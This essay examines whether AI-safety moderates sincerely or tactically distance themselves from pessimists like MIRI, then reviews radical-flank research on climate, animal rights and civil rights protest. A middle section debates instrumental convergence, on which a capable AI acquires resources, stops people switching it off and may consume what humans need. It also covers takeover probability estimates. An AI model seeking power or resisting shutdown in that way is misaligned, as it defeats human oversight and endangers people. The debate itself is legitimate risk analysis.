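When Amodei warns against doomerism, he calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. The second claim is about how the belief affects people who hold it rather than about AI, so someone could accept it while privately thinking that the odds are very bad.

Moderates distance themselves sincerely when they disagree with the radical flank and say so. They do it tactically when they choose their words for effect and would choose others if the politics changed. Many people probably do both at once. The difference matters because a well-informed person's sincere low estimate is some evidence that the risk is low, while an estimate chosen for effect is not. It also matters when advising moderates to stop distancing themselves, since a tactical moderate would only have to change strategy, while a sincere one would have to misreport what they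 think.

### Telling them apart

The most direct way to check whether moderates are sincere is to compare their public and private statements. Outsiders can rarely do this, but some moderates describe the difference themselves. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users. In 2025 he agreed with a critic that people who work with AI companies are less free to criticise them openly. He said that he makes harsher remarks in private, sometimes to fairly large groups, but that people can get away with saying a good deal in public too. This shows that he is more candid about companies in private, not that he holds a different view of the risk.

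People who report their real beliefs should change their estimates when the evidence changes. Somebody who has said 5% since 2020, through every new generation of models, may be keeping to that figure because it sounds safe, and somebody who has said 99% throughout may also be keeping to it for tactical reasons.

The last check is whether the message changes with the audience. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for about 13 years, criticizes Amodei on this point. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Amodei said that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard for policymakers to approach, and suggested working on more immediate risks as practice. That October, he told a podcast that he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Bensinger sees no excuse for calling the risks distant when Amodei expects powerful AI within years. The two statements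 are compatible, since a risk can be both large and hard to legislate for, but a senator and a podcast listener would have got very different impressions.

Laboratory leaders also have a commercial incentive to voice concern, because a company that warns about AI's risks can present itself as the responsible one to buy from. Quartz wrote that the argument in Amodei's 2026 essay might be sincere but called the timing "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated its chatbot, Claude, on the same day. AI companies release updates so often that the timing is weak evidence of a marketing motive.

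### Must powerful AI seek power?

MIRI's pessimism rests partly on the idea that a sufficiently capable AI will try to gain power whatever its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. If power-seeking comes with competence, and nobody can reliably give an AI goals that protect people, then one should expect building such an AI to end in disaster.

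In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei replies that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He has worked with AI systems for over a decade and thinks that people who don't build them underestimate how often a neat theory turns out wrong. He says pessimists also assume that a model will pursue one narrow goal and choose its actions purely by their results. Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters from the human writing used to train them.

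Amodei still thinks the danger is plausible. In his view, models do strange things, some of this behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive. He argues that intelligence combined with poor controllability is enough to make this dangerous. But he doesn't think reasoning from first principles can show that misalignment is certain, or even probable. He thinks people have to find out by studying actual systems.

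MIRI objected that he had misdescribed the classic case. Yudkowsky's best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. He says that he used a single goal only because it is easier to explain. Suppose that the AI values many things and divides its resources, R, among them. Its total satisfaction is then

U = w₁f₁(r₁) + w₂f₂(r₂) + … + wₙfₙ(rₙ), where r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R

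Here r₁ is the amount spent on paperclips, f₁ is how much the AI gets out of that spending, w₁ is the weight it gives to paperclips, and so on for staples and everything else. If even one of the f's keeps rising as the AI spends more, a larger R always allows a larger U. However many goals it has, the AI can therefore use all the matter and energy it can get, including what people need to live. It will leave people alone only if one of the terms gives enough weight to their survival, or if they can make taking their resources not worthwhile.

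Bensinger pointed out that MIRI had published a book-length account of its actual position. His colleague Harlan Stewart, who works on communications at MIRI, complained that Amodei never names the critics he means and so can always deny misrepresenting anyone. Stewart also thinks Amodei has reversed the burden of proof by asking for certainty that the project will destroy the world before changing course. Stewart went through the essay with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, which has a segment on the "inevitability" strawman.

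MIRI seems right about the number of goals. Amodei's other point is stronger, because the algebra assumes an agent that compares outcomes and always picks the highest-scoring one. One defender of Amodei described a coding system trained simply to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It might understand that seizing power would help it finish a program and still not try, much as a person can find an argument for world domination logically sound without acting on it. The defender was replying to a critic who had argued that even if someone built a powerful AI that didn't seek power, someone else could build a stronger one that did, probably with less effort. The defender accepted this but called it a separate argument, about reckless people rather than what AI will inevitably want. Thezvi expects the psychological complexity of today's models to fade as they improve, because he sees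 it as a way of coping with their limitations.

This disagreement is about what future training will produce, and experiments could shift it. Amodei notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to handle longer tasks, which is some evidence for the other side.

Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris, agrees with the core of Amodei's essay but puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. He wishes Amodei had separated what a reasonable government should do, given the danger, from what is achievable with current political will. Amodei mixes the two when he defends limited rules, arguing both that the evidence doesn't yet justify stronger ones and that extreme demands cause a backlash. Readers can't tell how much more he would ask for if he weren't worried about a backlash.

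### Does working as a moderate improve judgement?

Shlegeris has argued that moderate work is good for a person's thinking. He counts himself among the moderates, who look for safety measures that AI companies could easily adopt, while radicals campaign for burdensome restrictions. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know the technology and notice mistakes. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they first have to win. He says many of the campaigners he knows think almost constantly about what is persuasive and learn less from their daily work than he does from his.

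He concedes that moderates can become too friendly to the companies and that working inside one poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. He says none of this is a strong reason to think moderates have the right strategy. His evidence is his own impression of people he knows, and some of them disputed it. The main organiser of PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt, said he had thought a lot about how activism distorts judgement.

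A better objection is that physicists also have most of these advantages, including expert audiences and quick corrections, but this doesn't make physics the best way to reduce the risk from AI. Moderates also get their corrections from people at AI companies, who have their own slant on what is realistic. Shlegeris's argument is a decent reason to trust moderates on how much a monitoring system would cost a laboratory, but a much weaker reason to trust their estimates of catastrophe, because company staff can't check those either.

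Yudkowsky replied that moderates hold their beliefs because the beliefs sound moderate. He argued that people win approval in agreeable company by saying things like "AGI in 2050, 5% risk", but that fitting in doesn't make a belief true. Both of his examples came from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work.

One was a forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, though Yudkowsky dated it to 2021. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and put the median date at about 2050. Yudkowsky did object at the time, writing in December 2021 that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050", though he declined to name a year. Cotra's defenders reply that the forecast spread its probability over many decades and never ruled out an early arrival. In 2022 Cotra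 moved her median to about 2040, which is fair evidence that the original was too late.

The other was a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
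| People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

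Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple stage fallacy. People seldom give any step a probability close to 100%, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 90% each would give 53%, and six at 80% would give 26%. The list can also leave out routes to disaster that skip a step.

Yudkowsky wrongly described the second step as an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith was estimating the chance that there would be strong incentives to build a much more demanding kind of system. The figure still looks low now that companies are openly trying to build such systems. When one participant defended a figure of about 90%, another offered to bet against him.

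Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10% in May 2022. In an essay a year later, he argued that people shouldn't expect to become more worried in future, because today's estimate should already be the average of the estimates they might reach. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to rise to 20% or stay at 5% over the next few years should put the risk at 12.5% now. When he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He changed his mind with the evidence and said so publicly while joining a laboratory, which suggests that the original 5% was sincere, although his move towards Yudkowsky's view suggests that it was too low.

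Two mistakes that an opponent picked in hindsight can't show that moderates are wrong more often than radicals. Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years and has admitted this was an error. His circle may reward bold forecasts just as Open Philanthropy's rewarded cautious ones. One participant noticed that Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were talking past each other for much of the exchange, because Shlegeris was recommending moderate strategies while Yudkowsky was attacking moderate beliefs.

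### Discounting the highest estimates

Some people reach a modest estimate by discounting other people's. An employee of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, described finding the arguments of well-informed pessimists persuasive and reaching a middling-to-high probability of catastrophe. They then lowered it to about 5% because social pressure among people worried about AI might have inflated the estimates.

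There are good reasons to discount high estimates somewhat. People who find the arguments convincing are more likely to enter the field, and they talk to one another, so ten high estimates may amount to two or three independent opinions. But the 80,000 Hours employee saw that discounting also rewards exaggeration. If listeners halve whatever they hear, a researcher who believes 20% and wants them to act on 20% has to say 40%. Once listeners suspect this, they may cut the figure by more than half, even when the researcher honestly believes 40%.

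Nobody has shown that researchers inflate their estimates for this reason, and another participant in the discussion said they hadn't seen it happen. That person suspected that 5% was itself a polite way of saying "can't rule it out", and asked why people settle on 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Discounting a high estimate can also count the same doubt twice. Hinton's range of 10 to 20% already allows for colleagues who worry less, so a listener who halves it is correcting a number Hinton has already corrected. Publishing both the original and adjusted figures, as he did, avoids this. The discount should depend on how the speaker reached the estimate. Cutting a number merely because it is high guarantees a mistake if the danger really is high.

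### Moderate reviews of the book

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a certainty, and several reviewers who take the risk seriously objected to that. One was Clara Collier, who says in her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, that she belongs to the community of people who worry about superintelligent AI. Her main complaint is that the case for certain doom depends on AI jumping very quickly from below human ability to far above it, leaving no second try at making it safe. The book gives this jump two sentences in its introduction. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't need a fast jump, and she disagreed.

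Collier also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares accept evidence only when it suits them. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and thought its values would change beyond recognition as it rapidly improved itself. Companies now train AI on enormous amounts of text, and the book argues that this process will produce alien values too. MIRI could fairly answer that there may be two good reasons for the same conclusion, but Collier's point is still a reasonable challenge to anyone whose estimate of the risk has stayed near 100% while the technology changed completely.

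Some readers took Collier to mean that gradual progress would make everything fine. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she said she would agree with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die". She had deliberately said little about her own beliefs, and thought this was probably a rhetorical mistake.

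Bensinger answered MacAskill's review of the book in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and later said that MacAskill had been "cagey or spin-y" about his views. He thought MacAskill had called takeover risk "enormously important" to show that he wasn't a complete sceptic, so that his criticism of the book would carry more weight. MacAskill denied any spin. He called the risk high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an example, although he had said 1% to 10% on a podcast. He wanted an "everything and the kitchen sink" response, including ways to slow the period when AI speeds up its own development. Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident, but still expected most readers of the review to think MacAskill was less worried than he is.

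Shlegeris sided with MacAskill. He said the book's central claim was that superintelligence built on current trends would very probably kill everyone, and that people who reject that claim could reasonably answer it. MacAskill's account also fits what he has written elsewhere about slowing down an AI takeoff, so the disagreement looks sincere. But MacAskill had a practical reason to publicize it. He had once tried to interest someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety, and the person was put off because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a large part of the reason.

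Alexander recommended the book to general readers even though he is much less certain than its authors. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, he remarked that both camps honestly believe what they say and don't want to adjust it for publicity, yet each thinks its own message is better publicity. The incrementalists expect a cautious tone to keep them on good terms with academics, companies and governments. MIRI expects the public, tired of carefully tested messages, to respond to a blunt one. In either camp, a sincere person and a tactician would mostly say the same things, so the revealing cases are those where belief and convenience conflict. Alexander's recommendation was one of these, because the book makes his own view look timid.

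## How a more radical group can raise support for moderates

The donor MacAskill lost had lumped everyone worried about AI together, so an article by Yudkowsky counted against MacAskill too. A donor who could tell the two men apart might have read Yudkowsky's demand to shut down all large training runs and found MacAskill's proposals sensible and worth funding by comparison. Psychologists call the first reaction assimilation, because the audience's view of one group spreads to the other, and they call the second contrast.

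Researchers have tested for this contrast effect mostly with climate and animal rights groups, and mostly with radicals who break the law. The radical flank in AI safety largely writes books and open letters, so these results may not fully apply to AI.

### The steps from contrast to support

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe a chain that runs roughly as follows:

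1. People learn about a radical group and a moderate one, and see them as separate.
2. They judge the moderates less extreme than they would have done without the radicals for comparison.
3. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that now looks reasonable. Researchers measure this by asking participants whether they feel similar to its members.
4. Because they identify with the moderates, they support them more, for example by being willing to sign a petition or go to an event.

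The first step fails if the radicals get all the attention, because readers who have heard only of them have nobody to compare them with. Just Stop Oil was a British group that blocked roads and disrupted sports events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, found that British newspapers mentioned it far more often between 2022 and 2025 than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, which are much larger. Opponents can also try to make the public see moderates and radicals as one group. Berglund and colleagues describe attempts by the government and right-leaning newspapers to link Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party.

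The second step fails if dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone on their side. An unexpected riot during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona reduced support for the whole movement, according to a study cited in *The Radical Flank*, a review by Dasch, Bellm, Shuman and colleagues (2024). The third step may fail with people who oppose the cause. They might find the moderates less objectionable than the radicals and still feel they have nothing in common with either.

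The fourth step is hard to check because people may identify with a group after deciding to support it. Simpson and colleagues measured identification and support in the same sitting. They cite a study that followed people over time and found that each influenced the other, with identification having the stronger effect. Even if the step holds, people can support an organisation without supporting the law it wants.

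Radicals may also raise support for moderates by changing what people believe about others' opinions. Someone who assumes that most people dislike the radicals may infer that most people prefer the moderates, and then support the moderates too. Simpson and colleagues found signs of this in the second of their two experiments, but people also tend to assume that others share their own opinions, which would produce the same pattern.

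### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments with Americans. Each participant read about one group, answered questions about it, and then read about a second, moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately, which made four versions.

The first experiment, on animal rights, had 1,116 participants. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment, on the climate, had 1,656 participants. Its first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. The group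 either marched peacefully, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

The table gives the average support for the unchanging moderate group after people had read each version.

| What the first group was like | Animal rights (scale of 7) | Climate (scale of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
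| Radical demands, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second. To compare results on different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

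d = (average with the radical group − average without it) / standard deviation

By this measure, the gain is small, about 0.14 in both experiments. If one picked a person at random from those who had read about radical tactics and another from those who had not, the first would be more supportive of the moderates about 54% of the time.

Radical demands had no statistically significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, although people noticed and disliked the demands. In the animal rights study, radical demands cut support for the group that made them from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public gives more weight to what activists have done than to their stated aims, which any group can word however it likes.

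This finding matters for AI because a peaceful campaign for a halt belongs in the third row of the table. Support in that row is higher than in the first row in both experiments, by 0.22 points on one scale and 1.8 on the other, but either gain could be chance. The climate study had about 400 people in each version, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5.5. The effect of radical demands could therefore be as large as the 3.8-point gain from radical tactics. The demands also differed less from each other than the tactics did. Participants in the climate study rated the group's agenda 40 out of 100 for radicalness in one version and 66 in the other, while they rated its tactics 26 and 72. The experiments give no good evidence that radical demands help moderates, but they don't show that such demands have no effect.

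Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design probably favours contrast over assimilation. Participants encountered the two groups within minutes of each other. Outside the experiment, weeks may pass between hearing about one group and the other, and in that time a bad impression of the first can affect how people see the second. The researchers also found a small sign of assimilation in the climate data. After they allowed for the belief that other people supported the moderates, the remaining effect of the radical tactics was negative.

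The other limit is that nobody in these experiments read about the moderates alone. Every participant first read about another group, and the experiments varied whether that group was radical. The results therefore suggest what would happen if PauseAI became more aggressive or more polite, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen if it closed down.

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group, but they did not change participants' willingness to eat less meat in the first experiment or their support for climate policies in the second. Simpson and colleagues present this as good news because the radicals did no wider harm, but it may disappoint moderates who want a law passed. The moderate group's gain did not depend on whether participants were Democrats, Republicans or independents.

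### Attempts to repeat the result

At about the same time, and without knowing about the other studies, Dasch and colleagues ran two experiments. They used three versions of an invented newspaper article about two protest groups, in which both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or only the smaller was violent. The text about the peaceful larger group was identical in both versions that included it, so any difference in support for that group came from whether the smaller one was peaceful or violent.

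The first experiment had 485 British participants and concerned a university that was cutting back on green catering. Support for the peaceful group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent. That is an increase of 0.50 standard deviations, more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found. People also identified more with the peaceful group, as the theory predicts. Nearly all the participants already sympathised with environmental causes.

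People do not seem to have thought the peaceful group less extreme, though. In the paper's table, it scores slightly higher for extremity alongside a violent group, at 2.32 against 2.08. Another row of the table has its numbers in the wrong order, so these two may also be reversed by mistake. If they are correct, the moderates gained support without seeming less extreme. People may simply have preferred to side with a group that wasn't harassing others over a petition.

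The second experiment tested 455 Americans' views of a campaign against fracking. The peaceful group had only 0.16 standard deviations more support when a violent group was present, which was not statistically significant, and people rated it no less extreme. The violent group had 0.54 standard deviations less support beside a peaceful group than beside another violent one. The violent group's presence did raise support for the peaceful group among participants who already cared about the environment but not among the others, though the difference between the two sets of participants was too uncertain to rely on.

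In an unpublished study, *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans. The gain was 0.03, or practically nothing. Kane notes that his participants were less conservative than those in the original experiment and that the two halves of his small sample differed in education.

These results conflict less than they seem to. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size d, an experiment needs roughly

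n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each of the two groups it compares. For a gain of 0.50 that is 63 people per group, which is about what Kane had. For a gain of 0.14 it is 800 per group. Kane's result is good evidence against 0.50 and says almost nothing about 0.14. The fracking result of 0.16 is very close to what Simpson and colleagues found, but with only about 150 people in each group, Dasch and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero. The catering result is the odd one out.

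A large French experiment is harder to reconcile with the others. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports on a representative sample of 8,001 people who read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the activists, the climate movement and measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The researchers found no evidence that a more moderate climate group gained support. If they split participants evenly among these versions and a control, each group was large enough to detect a gain of 0.14. The positive effect appeared twice in America but not in France, so it probably depends on something about the audience or the groups that nobody has yet identified.

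The French result agrees with earlier work finding that extreme protest harms the movement that uses it. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump, according to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business. People identified less with a movement after reading about protests that were highly disruptive or harmful to others. The same protests attract attention, which creates the dilemma in the title. The experiments compared milder and more extreme protest and did not test whether a separate moderate group gained support.

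Other researchers disagree about whether radical protests damage more than the activists' own reputation. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two studies, one of 178 Australian psychology students and one of 511 people in Britain. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted property than of those who held placards, but their support for the wider climate movement didn't fall. Clara Vandeweerdt of the University of Copenhagen (2025) found that protests can reduce support for the activists' specific demand. Danes who saw coverage of activists blocking a road to oppose new motorways became more likely to want the motorways, even though disruptive protests generally led people to rank climate change as a more important problem.

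### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab, a London organisation that studies protest, knew in advance that Just Stop Oil activists would climb gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, for a week in November 2022. It commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 1,741 people on the Friday before the blockade and the same people again in the week after it ended. Of these, 1,415 answered both times.

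The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, the moderate group in the study, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise alone doesn't establish that Just Stop Oil caused it, because the COP27 climate summit in Egypt took place during the same fortnight and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests.

The researchers therefore looked at individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more between the two surveys also tended to grow more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support and 0.14 points more identification. But average awareness grew by only 0.21 points, from 2.71 to 2.92. Taking the figures at face value, awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for about 0.02 points (0.21 × 0.09) of the 0.06-point average rise in support, or about a third. Measurement errors may have hidden part of the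 link, but the radicals certainly did not cause all of the 2.6-percentage-point rise in the headlines.

Support for climate policies rose over the fortnight, which the researchers attribute mostly to COP27. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not account for the rise, and if anything their support fell slightly. There were also signs of polarisation, as greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with less support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth and more support among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people's overall awareness but not when they looked at changes over the fortnight, so it may mostly reflect differences that existed before the blockade.

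The survey could have created some of the contrast itself, because it asked people about a radical group and a moderate group one after the other. It was published in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024). Brent Simpson also led the American experiments, so the survey is not an entirely independent check on them. Berglund and colleagues say that surveys around real events have supported the radical flank effect "to a very small extent", which seems fair.

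### The effect over a longer time

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, followed eight German news outlets over several years. The moderate group was Fridays for Future, the school strike movement, and the radical group was Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. The researchers used a language model to rate how favourable 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments were towards Fridays for Future, and checked its ratings against those of three human readers.

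To separate the radicals' influence from that of other events, the researchers compared the effects of coverage of Last Generation and coverage of Fridays for Future. Over 30-day windows, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with more favourable articles about Fridays for Future in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but less favourable in right-leaning ones.

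These gains didn't build up. The arrival of Last Generation did not reliably change the long-run trend for Fridays for Future, and as the total number of articles about Last Generation grew, left-leaning comments were less favourable than would be expected from coverage of Fridays for Future alone. People who comment on news articles are an odd sample, and 88% of the relevant comments in right-leaning outlets were hostile to Fridays for Future anyway. Still, the German results and the British polling both suggest that contrast works mainly on people who are already sympathetic. Simpson and colleagues found no such divide between parties, perhaps because their participants read a neutral description rather than coverage shaped by a newspaper's opinion of the protesters.

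### Donors and the civil rights movement

Haines studied donations, which are a better test of commitment than survey answers. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), he examined those made to seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. The organisations ranged from the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the National Urban League, which relied on courts and negotiation, to the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which became much more militant. The moderates' income rose, contrary to a common belief that white donors had abandoned the cause as some activists grew more radical. The two militant groups lost much of their white support after they adopted the slogan "Black Power" in 1966.

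The groups seen as radical changed during this period. In its account of Haines, Social Change Lab counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals, as many white donors would have in the early 1960s when comparing it with the NAACP. By 1967 King looked moderate next to the advocates of Black Power, even though he was becoming more radical about poverty and the Vietnam War.

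Moderate leaders also disowned the radicals. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, condemned Black Power at the NAACP's convention in July 1966. Donors therefore saw a contrast and heard a disavowal at nearly the same time, and we can't tell from the accounts which mattered. Income had been growing before Wilkins spoke, so the disavowal can't explain all of the growth. But the campaigns and new civil rights laws of the early 1960s would have brought in money with or without a radical flank. The causation may even have run the other way, since Simpson and colleagues point out that activists sometimes turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

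Haines's donors may also have had different motives from the participants in an experiment. A foundation that fears riots has a reason to strengthen the people it can negotiate with, whether or not it identifies with them. James Ozden, who founded Social Change Lab, compared the Just Stop Oil result to "a good-cop, bad-cop approach" in an interview with Grist. The comparison fits the foundations better, because a suspect talks to the good cop to avoid the bad one, and someone who supports Friends of the Earth after a blockade isn't avoiding anything.

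### Bill McKibben and the carbon tax

Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied a case in which the radicals had unusual demands but used mostly lawful methods, which makes it the closest parallel to AI. In the early 2010s, the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org campaigned for universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. In a 2017 article, *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, Schifeling and Hoffman used software to map which ideas appeared together in American news coverage and how central each was to the debate.

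They found that the demand to sell fossil fuel shares made limited progress itself, but older liberal proposals that had been on the edge of the debate, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy. In their view, McKibben had widened the range of opinion, which moved a carbon tax closer to the middle. Dasch and colleagues count this among the favourable findings on radical flanks.

Some of the moderates openly rejected the divestment campaign. In October 2013 Drew Faust, then president of Harvard, refused to sell the university's fossil fuel shares, while calling climate change one of the world's most serious challenges. Schifeling and Hoffman did not test whether refusals like hers helped the carbon tax. They measured what newspapers discussed, not what readers came to support, and Congress passed no carbon tax. The negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement took place in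 the same years and would have drawn attention to climate policy anyway.

### Seen beside the radicals, or disowning them

Most of this research is about moderates whom the audience merely saw near radicals. Only some of it involves moderates who rejected them.

| Study | What separated the moderates from the radicals | What happened to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, both experiments | Different descriptions only; the moderates never mentioned the radicals | Support up by 0.14 standard deviations |
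| Dasch and colleagues, catering | Different descriptions only | Support up by 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | The article said the groups had split over tactics | Support up by 0.16, not significant |
| Ostarek and colleagues | Whatever people knew from the news; the study tested no disavowal | Support up by 2.6 percentage points, partly for other reasons |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Real coverage, in a period when Fridays for Future sometimes criticised Last Generation | Short-lived gains, and losses in right-leaning comments |
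| Haines | Leaders such as Wilkins condemned Black Power from 1966 | More money from white donors |
| Schifeling and Hoffman | Some institutions refused the radicals' demand | More press attention for the carbon tax |

The fracking experiment comes closest to testing whether distance helps, and the split didn't produce a large gain. Dasch and colleagues suggest that the split may be one reason their two experiments gave different results, because it could have reminded people that the moderates had belonged to the same organisation as the people who vandalised the mayor's house. But the experiments also differed in country, topic and recruitment method, so the comparison is weak evidence against distancing.

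Simpson and colleagues expect the opposite. They think moderates would gain more by explicitly dissociating themselves from radicals, because this would sharpen the contrast, and they advise doing so over tactics rather than aims. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a review from the University of Hamburg, recommends that radical and moderate groups emphasise the messages they share, so that moderates can use the attention radicals bring. Neither recommendation is based on an experiment that compared a moderate group criticising a radical one with a moderate group keeping quiet. The benefits researchers have measured come mostly from the presence of radicals, and moderates can receive them without criticising the radicals.

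### From blocked roads to high estimates

None of these studies used AI groups, but a few events in AI resemble the ones they tested. Members of Stop AI, a small American group, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and the attack on Altman's house was more extreme. The American experiments suggest that acts like these might slightly raise support for organisations that want audits and incident reporting, but the French one suggests that they would not. All of the experiments suggest that the activists responsible would lose support.

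Yudkowsky and Soares do neither of these things, and a high P(doom) is not a tactic. The results for radical demands suggest that contrast with radicals who write books should do little for moderates. But outsiders may not separate words from actions the way the experiments did. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, writes that a group counts as radical according to how legitimate outside audiences find its objectives, tactics and rhetoric. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* lists inflammatory rhetoric among the extreme tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. Some listeners who are told that their children will die may react more as they would to a blockade than to a policy proposal. That would make the radical flank more useful to moderates than the third row of the table suggests, but also more likely to put listeners off the whole subject.

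Extreme estimates also differ from extreme demands in that they could weaken support for the moderates' own proposals. If a senator hears one witness put the chance of extinction at 95% and a second put it at 10%, the second will seem calm and reasonable, and the senator may well prefer to work with them. But 10%, which would be alarming on its own, also seems low after 95%, and the size of the risk is the main reason to require outside testing. In the climate experiment, the moderate group's case for action stayed the same however extreme the other group was. With AI, the listener could come away liking the moderate more and worrying less. The first number might instead raise the senator's own estimate, as people's guesses often drift towards a number they have just heard.

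The first step in the chain is also weaker for AI, because the two camps are hard to tell apart. Amodei and Altman signed the same statement about extinction as many people who want to halt AI development, and some newspapers call all of them doomers. The radical groups are also presumably much less famous than Just Stop Oil, which 92% of the British adults in Social Change Lab's survey said they had heard of after its blockade. If few people know of MIRI and PauseAI, most of the public has little to contrast the moderates with.

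Officials, donors and company executives do know the difference between moderates and radicals. Radicals more plausibly help moderates by giving these people a reason to bargain, which may explain Haines's results, than by making moderates look reasonable to the public. An AI company might accept audits to avoid a halt, but only if it thinks a halt could happen. The radical flank would then help moderates by being strong enough to worry the companies, and a moderate who convinced everyone that the flank was ridiculous would weaken their own negotiating position.

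## How opponents and the public hear the disclaimer

An executive who can easily tell Amodei from Yudkowsky may still call both doomers in public. Moderates gain from distancing themselves from high estimates of catastrophe only if listeners see two groups, and opponents of regulation have a reason to present them as one.

### What opponents call Amodei

When a Threads user asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, whether Amodei was a doomer, a hype merchant or both, LeCun replied that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'", The Decoder reported. LeCun attributed this to dishonesty or moral corruption, or else to a superiority complex. Building AI is what most visibly separates Amodei from people who want a halt, but LeCun counts it against him.

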